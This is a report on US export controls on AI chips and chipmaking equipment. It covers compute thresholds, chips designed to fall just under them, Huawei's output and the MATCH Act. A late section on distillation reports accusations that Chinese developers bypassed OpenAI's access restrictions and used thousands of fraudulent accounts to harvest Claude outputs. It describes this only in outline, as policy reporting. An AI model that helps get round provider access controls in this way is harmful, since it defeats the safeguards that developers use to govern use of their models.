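However, each user's stored keys and values also take up memory, and the chip has to read them again for each new token. If they take 1 gigabyte per user, one H100 has room for 10 users alongside the model, and one H20 has room for 26. If eight chips share one copy of the model, each H100 has room for about 71 users and each H20 for about 87.

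| Most tokens per second, per chip | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| One user, short text | 48 | 57 |
| One chip with full memory | 420 | 1,080 |
| Eight chips sharing a model, with full memory | 2,980 | 2,110 |
| Limit set by arithmetic speed | 14,100 | 2,110 |

These figures are upper limits that leave out the time chips spend exchanging data. A single H20 produces about two and a half times as much text as a single H100, but eight H100s produce about 40 percent more than eight H20s. Shorter texts increase the H100s' lead because more users fit into memory. If each user needed 2 gigabytes of memory, the H20s would be ahead. For pretraining, an H20 has about a seventh of the performance of an H100, regardless of the length of users' texts.

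### The 2022 limits, and the chips that avoided them

The first rule restricted chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links. Its limit on arithmetic was 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The multiplication stops a company from changing the result by quoting a different number format. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way. The limit on link speed was 600 gigabytes per second.

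| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | 80 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | 80 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | 80 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | 80 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | 96 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | 141 |

A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by reducing just one property. It slowed the A100's links to other chips to make the A800, and did the same to the H100 to make the H800. Arithmetic speed and memory stayed the same.

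Limiting link speed was a reasonable guess, since large training runs in 2022 depended on it, but better software can make up for slow links, as DeepSeek showed with V3. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its 2023 rule that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Lin and Heim say the Commerce Department realized its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it.

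### The 2023 limits and the H20

The 2023 rule dropped link speed as a criterion, so exceeding the TPP limit of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a chip. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same total power. Cutting an H100 into four would give each piece a TPP of about 4,000, below the main limit, but the density would still be about 19. A company would have to cut it into ten pieces to get the TPP of each below 1,600, the lowest the rule covers, and then give each one its own memory and links.

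| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for selling a data center chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, normally denied |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, normally denied |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice and a 25-day review |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice and a 25-day review |

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside every row. Nvidia did this by taking a full-size H100 chip and disabling most of its arithmetic capacity. The disabled circuits still count toward the area, which lowers the density. Each H20 uses as much silicon as an H100, so the density limit did make designing around the rule more expensive.

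The rule that took effect in November 2023 no longer limited link speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second of the H100. Nvidia also gave it more and faster memory, which the rule didn't limit either. The H20 turned out to be well suited to generating the long answers of reasoning models such as o1, which appeared ten months after the rule took effect.

### Limits on memory

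The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the rules again in December 2024 by requiring a license for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies the requirement on the grounds that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth this memory provides. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule covers memory stacks that transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter. The bureau's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* exempts some sales by American and allied companies if the figure is below 3.3.

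Like performance density, bandwidth per unit of area doesn't change when a stack is divided into smaller ones. The rule restricted Chinese chipmakers' purchases of HBM for their own processors, but it applied only to memory sold separately, so Chinese internet companies could still buy H20s containing 96 gigabytes of HBM each. RAND warned in February 2025 that this gap would let China bypass the memory controls. It also criticized the delay between press reports of the plan in July 2024 and the rule in December, during which Chinese companies stockpiled HBM.

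The US government closed the gap in April 2025 by requiring a license to export the H20, but only for three months. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. This brought back link speed as a criterion 17 months after the 2023 rule removed it. Imposing a requirement directly on one company is faster than issuing a new regulation, but it leaves other manufacturers and foreign governments without a published rule that states the exact limits.

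### The January 2026 ceilings

The earlier thresholds determine which chips need a license, while the ceilings introduced in January 2026 determine which license applications officials will consider case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. JD Supra notes that President Trump's December 2025 announcement covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the ceilings closely fit these two chips. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both ceilings, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

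The H200 equals or beats the H100 on all four properties, so the policy is no longer meant to give China one kind of computing while withholding another. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that the controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The H200 was no less useful to a Chinese developer than in 2023, but American companies could now buy a considerably better chip.

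The Bureau of Industry and Security did close off the practice of designing special versions for China, which produced the A800, H800 and H20. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The rule also caps sales to China at half the computing power that the same product has supplied to American customers since its launch, so a product with no American customers can't be sold there. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment, so that a company can't sell a faster version under the same name.

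Sellers must report link speed and memory size, and the laboratory checks both, but neither has a ceiling. The definition of memory bandwidth leaves out memory that a chip reaches through its links to other devices, if that traffic already counts as link speed. A chip designed to draw on large amounts of outside memory could stay under the memory bandwidth ceiling. This is unlikely for now because chips must already have been sold in the United States, but it could become a problem if officials reused the definition in a rule without that requirement.

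### More limits or one broad one

One response to this history is to limit all four properties, but the effect depends on how the rule combines the limits. If a chip needs a license only when it exceeds every limit, as in 2022, a designer can avoid the requirement by reducing just one property. A rule that requires a license for exceeding any one limit forces the designer to keep the chip under all of them, which makes it much less useful. For example, a separate memory bandwidth limit of 3 terabytes per second in 2023 would have covered the H20.

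Such a rule also covers more products that have little to do with AI, such as a network processor with very fast links. More limits mean more work for exporters. One company that commented on the 2022 rule complained that only a few specialists could fully understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing legal sales. The bureau rejected the claim that so few people could understand the rule, but still simplified the calculations in 2023. Even with a longer list of limits, regulators have to guess which properties will matter, since a future method may depend on one that nobody thought to include.

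A single low limit on TPP would be simpler and harder to design around, but it would also cover consumer products. The limit would have to be below 2,368 to cover the H20, and Nvidia's RTX 4080, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 3,100. More consumer cards would exceed the limit each year. If hardware performance at a given price doubles every two years, the rate RAND gives, a card with a TPP of 1,200 would have a successor at 4,800 for the same price after four years.

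The 2023 rule spares most gaming chips by exempting those with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, provided their makers neither design nor market them for data centers. Companies can export more powerful gaming chips to China after giving advance notice. Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300, was above the threshold, and the company released a slightly slower version for China that was below it. The exemption makes the rule depend partly on what manufacturers say a chip is for, which they can change more easily than the chip itself.

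In *Part III*, a report on building verification devices into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think governments could safely exempt consumer chips. They argue that large companies avoid these chips for legal and practical reasons, that there are too few of them to build many large clusters, and that anyone who bought a large share would attract attention. They also suggest a small tax on fast networking in consumer products, which ordinary users rarely need. But the Chinese orders for millions of RTX Pro 5500s, which are professional rather than gaming graphics cards, show that large companies will buy weaker chips in huge numbers when they can't get better ones.

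Aarne and Petrie accept that every technical threshold is imperfect and needs regular revision. They consider the 2023 definition a success because smuggling replaced legal workarounds. That seems right for training chips, but the H20 remained a legal workaround for inference until April 2025.

### A limit that moves with the newest chips

The rule could cap exports at a fraction of the best American chip's performance instead of at a fixed number. If the fraction were a quarter and performance doubled every two years, China could buy chips about four years behind the best. The limit would rise as American chips improved, without a new political decision each time, and gaming cards would be less likely to reach it. The January 2026 ceilings resemble the limit such a policy might set at one point in time, since the H200 has 44 percent of the B200's arithmetic speed and 60 percent of its memory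 bandwidth. The House committee's proposal to sell China only chips slightly better than those it makes itself would also create a changing limit, but one based on Chinese chips instead of American ones.

A moving limit suits a government that wants to keep a lead over China. It does not prevent China from gaining a particular capability, because the chips on sale improve every year. An American chipmaker could also raise the limit by launching a new product, and Chinese buyers could plan their purchases around the expected increases.

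A government that wants to deny a capability would have to keep lowering the limit. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a capability threefold each year, a limit of 4,800 would have to fall to about 180 after three years to have the same effect, and many new laptops exceed that. Even this would not be enough, since a buyer can always combine more chips under the limit. A limit on single chips can make a large cluster more expensive and less efficient, but it can't control how much compute a country has.

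### Limiting the total quantity

A limit on the number of chips restricts total compute directly, whether the chips are used for pretraining, RL or inference. The 2026 policy limits the quantity of each product, and the November 2026 rule added a limit on computing power rented abroad. The House committee's proposed 10 percent cap on China's total compute would be stricter than either.

The product limits in the January rule are generous because they count all American sales since a chip's launch. If American customers had received 2 million units of a chip, China could receive 1 million. Each newly approved product would add another allowance. The allowance depends on how much American customers buy, not on an estimate of how much compute would be dangerous in China.

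A limit on total quantity still requires a choice of unit. If officials capped total TPP across all products, a buyer could choose 6.7 H20s in place of each H100 and get eight times the memory bandwidth for the same TPP. Chinese companies that mainly wanted to generate text would do this. Separate limits on total TPP and total memory bandwidth would prevent it, and would involve much less guesswork than limits on single chips. However, officials would need a reliable count of the chips China already has, including smuggled ones and those made by Huawei, and the certificates required since January 2026 record only licensed sales.

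## Do controls on chipmaking equipment hold when the important chip changes?

Controls on chipmaking equipment rely less on guessing which properties of a chip will matter than chip rules do, because a factory needs much the same machines to make any advanced processor. They are therefore a hedge against mistakes in the chip rules. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, made a strong version of this case in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). He said that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips" and probably won't be able to for years.

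### How chips are printed, stacked and packaged

A lithography scanner shines light through a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines then etch away material, deposit new layers and inspect the result, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion scanners because they put water between lens and wafer, use light of 193 nanometers and can print lines about 38 nanometers wide in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometers and can print lines about 13 nanometers wide. (Names such as "7 nm" are labels for a generation of manufacturing and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

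A factory without EUV can print part of a dense pattern, etch it, and then print more lines in the gaps. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses this method to make 7 nm chips with DUV machines. But each pass takes machine time and can ruin chips. If every pass spoils 1 percent of the chips, printing twenty layers once each leaves 82 percent intact. Printing each layer four times leaves only 45 percent intact, and the scanners can handle only a quarter as many wafers.

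Large chips suffer most from defects. If defects fall at random, then

yield = e^(−D × A),

where yield is the share of working dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), A is the area of a die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 20 percent of SMIC's dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B were fully functional in early 2025, though the Financial Times reported 40 percent for its AI chips. Each die measures 666 square millimeters, so a wafer holds about 80 and gives 16 good ones. At the same defect rate, a die of 400 square millimeters would have a yield of 38 percent, and a wafer would give about 50 good ones. Epoch AI reports that Huawei made this change. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two of the large dies, and its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters. One wafer now supplies roughly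 25 chips instead of 8, but each chip has less room for circuits.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a separate bottleneck. A memory maker stacks thin memory dies and connects them with vertical wires, which takes special etching and deposition tools. Losses multiply with each layer, so if each of 12 layers has a 95 percent chance of success, only 54 percent of the stacks work. Packaging, which joins processor and memory, causes further losses. About a quarter of Huawei's 910Cs failed at that stage, according to CSIS. A country can therefore have plenty of processor dies and still be unable to finish many AI chips.

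### The rules and their gaps

No EUV scanner has ever reached China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) dates the block to 2019, three years before the first American rule on AI chips. The United States issued rules on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and 2024. In 2023, Japan began to require licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began to require them for the more advanced immersion scanners.

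SMIC used the intervals to stock up on equipment. By late 2024 it had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 advanced wafers a month, according to CSIS, but lacked American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. The United States had restricted some of those machines only for certain buyers and uses. Two little-known Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought them legally after telling the sellers they would make only older chips. CSIS's sources say the companies then sold unused equipment to SMIC, which had it in its most advanced plant by early 2025. Huawei also used shell companies to obtain more than 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC in Taiwan. In January 2025 the United States responded with the Foundry Rule, which allows foundries to make advanced chips only for approved designers.

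The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (US Congress, 2026), or MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would close several gaps. It covers any chipmaking machine that China and a few other countries can't yet make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Officials would have to judge what China can make instead of predicting which machine will matter. The bill also names some machines, including tools for the vertical wires in HBM and all immersion scanners, whatever their precision. Earlier rules set precision thresholds for scanners, which left equipment controls with some of the same weaknesses as chip controls.

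To stop transfers like SiEn's, the bill restricts sales to every plant connected with Huawei and to any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, or up to 240 with a waiver. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, claiming authority over any that contain controlled American content, however small the share.

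ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that a statute would be much harder to reverse than the present rules, which any administration can change. But the MATCH Act, as introduced, would expire after five years. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed it. Negotiators had also replaced the ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that companies get American permission.

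### How much Huawei can produce

Huawei doesn't publish its chip output. Epoch AI estimated it for 2026 by adding up how many chips each of Huawei's memory sources could support.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
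| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expected, according to a press report. Epoch AI converts this total to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is under 4 percent, or at most 6 percent using the extremes of the estimates. H100-equivalents compare theoretical arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips do worse in practice because their software is less mature.

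The estimate for Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, had sent samples of a recent type (HBM3E) to chip designers, but its yields were 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. XMC had a small production line under construction and no confirmed output. Without the 240,000 chips that depend on these two companies, Huawei's share would be about 3.3 percent. It is also unclear whether the 950PR uses HBM. Tom's Hardware says it does, but Epoch AI infers from the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph that it uses a simpler type of memory.

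Other estimates are similar or lower. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire put Huawei's 2026 share at under 3 percent in a median case and about 4 percent in a high case. For 2027, the shares fell to 1 percent and 2 percent, respectively. The high-case figures match the ones Anthropic later cited. According to the Hudson Institute, a think tank, the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026.

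McGuire's high case assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, which he described as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI's main estimate was later the same number. Forecasters may therefore be underestimating Huawei's production, but an error of this size changes Huawei's share by only one or two percentage points.

Epoch AI concludes that memory is the main limit on Ascend production, and estimates of SMIC's processor capacity support this. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. CSIS reported a target of 50,000 for the end of 2025. If SMIC made nothing else, 50,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 3.6 million finished 910Cs a year at CSIS's yields, more than twice as many Ascends as Epoch AI expects in 2026. Some of that capacity has to go to phone chips and other customers.

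### Progress to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and would have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures shows that, with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Even if Huawei added smuggled HBM equal to ten times its usable domestic supply that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much.

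According to Huawei's roadmap, the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will be four times as fast as the 950. Better lithography can provide little of that gain, since SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Most of it has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, and both make each manufacturing failure more expensive. TSMC's processes fit about twice as many transistors per square millimeter as SMIC's, and Epoch AI expects that to remain true through 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, but not in Ascend chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship a stacked chip made with a finer process.

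A Chinese EUV machine would remove the most durable of these limits. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce advanced lithography machines before 2030. A prototype can be years away from production, because a factory needs machines that print thousands of wafers with very few errors.

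### A large share of a small market

Forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency are compatible with these estimates, because China could meet them and still be far behind in total compute. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies toward 70 percent self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect an even larger share for AI chips alone.

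Market share measures who supplies the chips China buys, so a Chinese company's share can rise even as the country gets fewer chips. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 34 percent of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or about 29 percent. If Nvidia's shipments stopped and nothing replaced them, Huawei's share would rise to about 43 percent without Huawei shipping any more chips, while Chinese companies would get a third fewer chips overall.

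Unit counts also overstate Huawei's position. According to Epoch AI's figures, the average Ascend made in 2026 is equivalent to about 0.6 H100s, and the average Nvidia chip to about 3.9. Eric Xu, who leads Huawei, claims that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, but he concedes in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* that the company can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers.

### Which hardware changes the controls survive

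Equipment controls should keep working if processor designs change. A chip built for one type of model, or for inference instead of training, still benefits from densely packed transistors, which are hard to make without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Even a Chinese copy of Nvidia's H20, which has modest arithmetic speed, would need high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

A greater need for memory bandwidth would narrow the gap between individual Nvidia and Huawei chips. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT at arithmetic but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes prices of $40,000 and $20,000, at which the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Running a 70-billion-parameter model stored as 8-bit numbers, the B300 could generate at most about 114 tokens per second for a single user, and the 950DT about 57. Huawei would benefit, but the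 supply of HBM would still determine how many of these chips it could make.

The controls would be weaker if AI chips could do without HBM. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips already do. Huawei's 950PR specializes in processing prompts, which needs less bandwidth than writing the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, some other inference chips use phone memory, and one company is trying to bond ordinary memory directly to the processor. CXMT makes ordinary memory on a large scale without EUV. Its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned plants could take the total past 600,000. If such designs became standard, HBM would no longer be the bottleneck, and the controls would depend on SMIC's lower transistor density and its wafer capacity.

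Huawei already tries to make up for weaker chips with quantity. One of its systems links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This approach could give China a few very large clusters, and CSIS thought in 2025 that China could build one with a million Ascends. But McGuire calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much total compute as Nvidia.

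### Machines already in China

A ban on new sales does not affect machines already delivered. China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to a House committee report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. That was 39 percent of the main suppliers' revenue. IO+ counts more than 300 DUV machines in Chinese factories, and its article *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that companies have stockpiled enough equipment for about three years of expansion.

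Servicing gives governments some control over these machines. Scanners need regular calibration, software updates and spare parts, and IO+ reports a claim that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without them. Refusing to service equipment could therefore affect production sooner than banning sales. The softened MATCH Act leaves the decision about servicing to the officials who grant licenses. Chinese companies could train their own technicians and take parts from spare machines, so the 12-to-18-month estimate is probably least reliable for the oldest and best-understood equipment.

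### Allies and time

The United States can't operate these controls alone, because the most important scanners are Dutch and many other tools are Japanese. In November 2026 the Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales to China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government considered the bill's reach over those sales unacceptable between partners. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

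Washington could still force compliance through the American parts in ASML's machines. That might work for several years because the parts are hard to replace, but it would give European and Japanese companies a reason to develop substitutes. China could also retaliate. Its commerce ministry warned that the bill would "seriously undermine" the stability of the chip supply chain, according to The Next Web, and China has already restricted exports of rare earths. If the Netherlands and Japan refused to cooperate and Washington backed down, tighter American rules would mostly shift orders to Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

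Equipment controls also take years to have their full effect. SMIC was producing 7 nm chips in July 2021, about two years after the block on EUV, and the block has mainly held it near that level since. If Congress passes the MATCH Act in December 2026, allies could have until August 2027 to respond, and Chinese stockpiles might last until late 2029. Unless Congress renewed it, the law would expire at the end of 2031, not long after the earliest date Epoch AI gives for competitive Chinese machines. A ban on new DUV scanners might therefore have its full effect for only about two years. On Amodei's timetable, which ends by 2030, the earlier block on EUV and any refusal to service existing machines would matter much more than a new ban on sales.

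## How far can copying from stronger models make up for missing compute?

Export controls restrict chips and chipmaking equipment, but a developer can also use distillation, training its own model on the answers that American models give. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls don't cover distillation, even when a company does it on a large scale without permission.

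### Why imitation is cheap

A developer has a stronger model, the teacher, answer a set of prompts, if possible with its reasoning written out. The developer discards answers that are wrong or badly written, then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pretraining. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask. Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

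Copying from a stronger "teacher" model takes little compute because the teacher's training already covered the search for correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. In reinforcement learning (RL) with 16 attempts per problem, it has only about a 15 percent chance of finding at least one correct solution, and without one it learns nothing. A teacher that has been through RL can often supply a correct solution on its first attempt. The student then learns from every token of that solution, while RL would give it one grade for the whole attempt.

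Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. At the speed of V3's training, this would take about 630 hours on one H800 and cost less than $1,300 in rent. By comparison, DeepSeek used 101,000 H800 hours for R1-Zero. Several passes through the text would multiply the student's training cost, but it would still be small. This figure excludes the cost of generating the teacher's answers and of pretraining the student, which must already be a capable model to learn much from such examples.

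### What students learn, and what they miss

DeepSeek tested distillation by training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples from R1. According to the Hindustan Times, one small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Epoch AI compares R1 with four students built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
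|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters but comes close to R1's score on competition mathematics. It falls further behind on graduate-level science, and the smallest student does badly on everything except MATH, the easier mathematics test.

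DeepSeek's R1 paper also reports applying RL directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps, that model scored 47 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the student model that had copied R1. For a model of this size, copying therefore produced a better result with less compute. DeepSeek cautioned that going beyond current models might still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

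Results on single tests can exaggerate the saving. Compared with ordinary models that score the same, the student models needed several times less pretraining compute on GPQA but at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds this difference suspicious and looks for evidence from broader sets of skills. Olmo 3, a fully open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of how it was trained, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they came from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. The mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts, however.

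Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. He also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model needs its own large-scale RL to reason well in many environments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, says the result depends partly on how much compute the copier has for training. A chip shortage therefore limits copying too, though much less than it limits independent discovery.

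### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. Just Security quotes a disclosure in which OpenAI accuses DeepSeek employees of writing programs to collect outputs from American models and of bypassing OpenAI's access restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also accused Alibaba in June, and published much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September.

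| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February or June | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
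| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million. They can't simply be added to the earlier counts, because Alibaba's two periods overlap. They also cover more than copied answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as their own models' output, and saved at least some of those replies for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, to help build its RL environments and study model designs.

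Some campaigns have nonetheless been much larger than DeepSeek's experiment. On its busiest days, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges, almost four times the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had used. Ho thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what he considers enough to distill R1. But the 150,000 exchanges reported for DeepSeek in the February disclosure were too few to explain much of its progress up to then, unless Anthropic missed most of DeepSeek's exchanges. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the actual impact of the February campaigns "very mixed".

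The US government has supported the accusations. The White House issued a memorandum on unauthorized distillation in April 2026. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, without detection. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts both statements. Kratsios's statement doesn't match Anthropic's September account well. Anthropic said the requests Moonshot relayed went mostly to Opus, a less advanced model, and described only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu.

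Beijing rejected the claim that Chinese developers were distilling maliciously, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot, which also included the use of restricted chips, entirely unfounded. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The Hindustan Times adds that few Chinese researchers consider the practice unethical, since American companies built their own models on text they took freely from the internet. Fortune (2026) makes a similar comparison, noting that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books for training.

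No outsider has verified the exchange counts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* labels them "provider-reported allegations" and warns that rising scores for Chinese models don't establish how much of their progress came from copying. Anthropic can see who opened an account and what the user asked, but not everything that happened to the answers afterward. It also has a commercial interest in the dispute and has asked Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation.

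Some evidence of copying doesn't depend on Anthropic's logs. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This suggests they trained on some output from American models, though they could have picked it up from the web, where such text is common. A hidden statistical watermark that survived training would be stronger evidence, because an independent laboratory could test for it.

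Perhaps the most persuasive evidence that distillation helps comes from inside the Chinese company ByteDance. In July 2026, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distill other companies' models and acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. He had little reason to exaggerate the value of a practice he was giving up.

### Half of a 13-month lead

In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors tighter chip controls, estimated how much distillation helps Chinese AI developers catch up. According to ChinaTalk, the institute reasoned that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The measured gap is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the other 6.5 to distillation.

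The link between the ratio and the lead is the earlier delay formula, counted in months:

months = 12 × ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth),

where the ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and yearly growth is the factor by which the follower's effective compute rises in a year. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. A ratio of 16 gives 13 months if yearly growth is about 13-fold:

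12 × ln(16) / ln(13) ≈ 13.

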